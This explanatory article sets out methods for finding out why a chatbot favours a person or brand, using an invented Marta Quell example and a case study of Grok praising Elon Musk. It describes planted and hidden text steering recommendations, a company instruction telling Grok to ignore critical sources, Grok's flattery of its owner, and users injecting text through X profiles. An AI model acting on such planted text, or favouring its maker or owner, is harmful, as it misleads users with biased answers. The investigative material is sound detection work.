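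A company can also make its model favour someone without instructing it to. If it deliberately trained the model to prefer a business partner, most of the results would look like those of ordinary training.

### With and without search

Turning search off is the easiest test to run, but it can rule out only a page that the model has to fetch. If the chatbot keeps recommending Quell, she or her friends could still be responsible, because the model may have trained on their forum posts.

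If the recommendations stop when search is turned off, they depended on the web, but not necessarily on anything planted there. In July 2025, xAI said that its Grok 4 model, when asked for its opinion, might search for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said. Willison (2025) records that xAI then added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis instead of Musk's stated beliefs. Turning search off before that change might have made Grok agree with Musk less often, and an investigator could have wrongly blamed planted pages when the cause was Grok's searches for its owner's opinions.

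*The Popular Get More Popular*, the November 2026 brand audit, ran this comparison with 80 shopping questions based on real Italian searches for insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. It tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar, each with search on and off. In each setup, it asked every question ten times on its own and ten times after each of three short descriptions of a buyer, which produced 19,200 answers in total.

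The researchers measured a brand's popularity by how often people searched for it on Google. A brand with ten times as many searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with the models' web search off and 0.89 more with it on, so web search did not reduce the advantage of popularity. This is most likely because the models had already learned about popular brands in training, though those brands also have more web pages to find.

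Little can be inferred about any one brand from this average, because search could help some obscure brands and hurt others without changing the overall pattern. When two answers to the same question came from similar searches, they tended to name similar brands, so search probably did affect which brands appeared. Gemini searched the web for only 44% of its answers when search was available, so an investigator should check that a search took place before counting an answer as "search on".

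In a second experiment, the researchers gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one page. On average, that page ranked 0.44 places higher under its real brand (3.21) than under an invented one (3.65). Nobody had planted anything for the real brands, so an advantage revealed by a name swap can come from ordinary fame. When asked to guess the brand from a page with its names removed, the models were right 38% of the time, so changing the name does not always hide whose page it is.

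### Removing pages, hidden text and memories

If search makes a difference, the investigator next finds out which page is responsible. The investigator saves the pages behind an answer, gives them to the model directly and repeats the question, leaving out a different page each time. If the model favours the subject much less when a particular page is missing, that is good evidence that the page affected the answer. Commercial chatbots seldom let users do this, so the investigator usually has to use the developer's programming interface (API), where the system prompt and the way the model reads pages may differ from those in the chatbot.

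Two pages that make the same claim can hide each other's effect, because when one is removed the other still supplies the claim. The investigator should also remove similar pages together. Removing a page also shortens the material and moves later pages up, so it helps to substitute a neutral page of similar length.

A list of sources cannot replace this test. In the brand audit, 95.5% of the brands GPT-5.5 mentioned with search on were named in at least one page it had retrieved, but sometimes the model had searched for the brand by name. On travel questions, its first search already named the brand in 45% of its mentions of the most popular brands, compared with 7% for the least popular. A model that knows Quell's name could also search for her, and the pages it found would then look like the reason it recommended her.

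For a document, the investigator asks the chatbot to score the original file and a copy that contains only the words a human reader can see. If Quell's proposal scores 9 out of 10 and the copy scores 6, hidden text is the likely cause. But making the copy can also remove headings, tables and picture descriptions, which could lower the score too. Equal scores mean little unless the chatbot can repeat a harmless sentence hidden in the file, which shows that it reads hidden text.

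If a fresh account recommends Quell as often as the manager's does, a saved note is probably not the main cause. The two accounts should have the same location, subscription and model, because companies sometimes give different users different versions of a product.

### Dates, other models and company instructions

An effect from search can begin within days of a page going online. *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility* (Varga, 2026) puts the delay for knowledge learned in training at 12 to 24 months, though developers now often release new models every few months. Companies can change their instructions to a chatbot at any time. The investigator needs answers saved from before the page appeared, which few people will have unless they were already monitoring the chatbot. A page's printed date can be wrong, and its publication may coincide with a model update or a burst of press coverage.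 Asking about Pratt over the same period helps rule out changes that affect everyone.

Older models can help show whether a planted page influenced a model through training. A model whose training ended before the page existed can't have learned from it, so if that model favours Quell, there must be another reason. If only newer models favour Quell, the page may be the cause, but anything else that changed between the models could be too.

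Comparing different companies' chatbots is a better way to detect favouritism caused by instructions than favouritism caused by planted text. If only one company's chatbot recommends Quell, its instructions or training may be responsible. If all the companies' chatbots do, they may have learned from the same honest articles or planted posts. Developers also sometimes train their models on another model's answers, which can spread a preference from one company's model to another's.

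How someone collects the answers can also create a difference. Żatuchin (2026), in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, found that in one set of questions a length limit cut off 83.1% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers mid-sentence, compared with 2.2% of GPT-5.2's. If Quell's name usually came near the end, Gemini would seem to favour her less. Models also differ in how many names they give. On questions about gifts, one model named an average of 8.41 brands per answer and another 0.94, while on another subject the averages were 3.01 and 3.91. Comparing Quell with Pratt within each model is therefore safer than comparing her totals between models.

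To test for instructions from the company running a chatbot, an investigator can ask the underlying model the same questions through the API, without the company's system prompt. If the favour disappears, the prompt is a likely cause, though the product may also use a different version of the model. Such instructions sometimes become public. Fortune (2025) reported in February that xAI had confirmed and reversed an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

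When a model favours its own maker, changing what it is told about who made it can help show why. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred whichever company they had been told made them, even when this was false. If text planted to promote one company had caused the preference, it would not be expected to switch like this. Models showed a similar preference for the chief executive of their supposed maker, but they also favoured better-known executives overall, so both their sense of identity and what they had learned in training seemed to matter.

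### Marta Quell's results

Suppose an investigator asks a model which cold-storage consultant a small dairy should hire, and repeats the question 40 times under each set of conditions. The numbers here are made up.

| Conditions | Answers recommending Quell | Answers recommending Pratt |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's account, search on | 34 | 5 |
| New account, search on | 32 | 6 |
| New account, search off | 10 | 3 |
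| Same model through the API, search off, no system prompt | 9 | 3 |
| Another company's model, search off | 8 | 2 |
| Older model, trained before 2024, search off | 3 | 3 |

The new account recommends Quell almost as often as the manager's does, so a saved note is not the main cause. Turning search off reduces her total from 32 to 10, which means most of the recommendations depend on the web. Quell's proposal scores 8.4 on average and a copy containing only its visible words scores 8.3, so there is no sign that hidden text helped her.

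The chatbot's searches usually return the same five pages. When the investigator gives all five to the model through the API, it recommends Quell 33 times out of 40. Removing only a trade blog reduces this to 31, and removing only a business directory reduces it to 30, but removing both reduces it to 11. The directory had copied its description of Quell from the blog.

The blog belongs to Quell's brother-in-law, who published the post on 9 May. A farming association that monitors chatbots had asked the same question 40 times in April and asked it another 40 times in June. Quell was recommended in 12 of the April answers and 33 of the June answers, while Pratt's total hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the post caused most of the recommendations. It doesn't prove that the brother-in-law wrote the post for chatbots, since he may just admire Quell. An email from Quell asking him to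 use the exact question a dairy manager might type would settle that.

The ten recommendations with search off are harder to explain. The system prompt is probably not the cause, because the model gives almost the same result without one. The newer model recommended Quell ten times and the older one three times. If the two models were equally likely to recommend her, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

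The investigator therefore asks each model 400 times, and gets 100 recommendations from the newer one and 30 from the older. Chance is no longer a plausible explanation, but the cause is still unclear. In 2024, a respected magazine published a long profile of Quell, and her friends posted 30 flattering comments on trade forums. The newer model could have learned from either or both, and another company's model could have too. The investigator can't retrain the model with the comments removed, and asking another thousand times wouldn't show which source made the difference.

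The investigator can therefore conclude that the blog post and its copy caused most of the recommendations made with search on, but cannot tell whether planted text contributed to the rest.

### Inside the model and its training data

Researchers can also examine the internal activity of an open model, whose weights anyone can download. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built a probe to estimate whether a model took a fact from the text it was given or from its training. The probe is a small classifier like those Ye and colleagues used.

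To train it, they needed examples where they knew whether the model's answer came from its memory or from the text it was given. They took passages from Wikipedia, picked out a name in each and tested whether the model could supply that name without the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to remember it. Otherwise they left the name in, so the model had to read it. This gave them between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

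The best probes scored about 0.95 to 0.96 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the words of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording revealed part of the answer but not most of it. The simpler kind of probe was also 92% to more than 99% accurate on two other sets of questions.

A harder test paired facts the model already knew with unrelated passages that happened to contain the right answer. The simpler probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex one scored 0.541, little better than guessing. The probe can therefore label an answer as coming from a passage just because the word appears there. This could easily happen with Quell, whose name would appear on the retrieved pages whether or not the model had learned about her in training.

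When the model knew a fact and the passage also contained it, the probe pointed to the passage 87.1% of the time. So if the probe points to the passage for Quell, the model may still have learned about her in training. Brink and colleagues also say that the method works poorly when an answer has no clear name to examine, as with a warm tone or a missing criticism. Each model needs its own probe, and outsiders can't see the internal activity of most commercial models. Even a perfect probe would only show that Quell's name came from training, not whether it came from the magazine profile or her friends' comments.

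Researchers can only look for the source in a model's training data if they have access to that data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, and in 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches this data for long word-for-word matches with a model's answer. If OLMo called Quell "the quiet genius of the milk vat", the tool could find every training document containing the phrase.

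A match shows that the model could have learned the phrase from that document, but not that it did. A common phrase may match thousands of pages, and the tool would miss an opinion the model had paraphrased. Copies also make it hard to find the original author, as Waight and colleagues found with Chinese state news. To establish that a document caused a preference, researchers would have to train a similar model without that document, as Graf and colleagues did with small models. That would cost far too much for most investigators.

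### Grok's praise of Elon Musk

In November 2025, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, began to praise Musk for almost everything. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Grok called Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. It also said it would have picked Musk over Peyton Manning in the 1998 NFL draft. According to CNews' French report *Il est plus en forme que LeBron James* (2025), Grok justified the comparison with James by claiming that working 80 to 100 hours a week takes more endurance than playing basketball. Many of these replies later disappeared from X.

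On 20 November, Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me". Adversarial prompting means wording a question to push an AI system into saying something it normally wouldn't, so Musk was blaming Grok's users. Their prompts would not count as planted text, but his explanation put the cause outside the company, as a claim of planted text would.

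Some of the questions, such as whether Musk would make a better film star than Tom Cruise, do look like attempts to provoke Grok, so Musk's explanation may account for some of the sillier answers. But it doesn't account for Grok's answers to straightforward questions, such as naming Musk when someone asked who was the single greatest person in modern history. Engadget points out that Musk did not explain how such questions could be adversarial, and The Daily Beast noted that many of the prompts were open-ended.

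The timing and the differences between versions of Grok suggest that xAI caused its praise of Musk. Engadget noted that the praise began around the same time as an update to Grok 4.1. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reported that xAI had updated Grok's system prompts three days earlier. The private version of Grok gave an ordinary answer about LeBron James, while the one on X did not. The two versions may not have been running the same model. If they were, training alone can't explain the difference, but the instructions or the posts that Grok read on X might, though one question is too few to be sure.

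404 Media said in *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* that someone had seemingly reprogrammed Grok to praise Musk. That claim needs evidence as well. Even if the change came at a suspicious time, xAI could have intended it, or it could have been an unexpected effect of an update meant to do something else. xAI did not answer Engadget's questions.

Two months later, a more neutral question gave a similar result. The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* describes a demonstration by the nonprofit CivAI that asked 20 models to choose their favourite person from Musk, three other AI company leaders and Mahatma Gandhi. The Decoder's reporter ran it ten times. Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 chose Musk every time, while the older Grok-3 and nearly all the other models chose Gandhi. Grok 4.1 Fast's stated reason was that Musk led the company that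 built it.

The question didn't push any model towards Musk, so Grok sometimes favours him without adversarial prompting. Musk's fame doesn't easily explain the difference between Grok-3 and the newer models, because Grok-3 would have had information about him too. The most likely cause is something xAI changed in training or in what it told the models about themselves. The demonstration can't show whether xAI intended the preference, and choosing Musk from five names is different from claiming that he is fitter than an athlete.

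Asking Grok the same provocative questions about another billionaire would have tested Musk's explanation better. If Grok had also declared Bill Gates fitter than LeBron James, it would have been going along with the questions rather than favouring Musk. Rude Vulture's *Elon Musk’s mention radically impacts Grok’s answers* describes such a comparison, in which Grok judged the same claim about the fall of Rome differently depending on whether the user credited it to Gates or Musk. A few exchanges reported on a little-known website are weak evidence, but the method is sound, and xAI could have repeated it thousands of times.

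Outsiders can manipulate Grok. IBTimes UK (2026) reported that in August 2026 users got it to post abuse about Musk by putting the words in their own X profiles, which Grok then repeated. In that case, people could identify the text, where it was and how Grok came to read it. But Musk did not name any prompt that had manipulated Grok into its praise in November 2025, or anyone who had written one.
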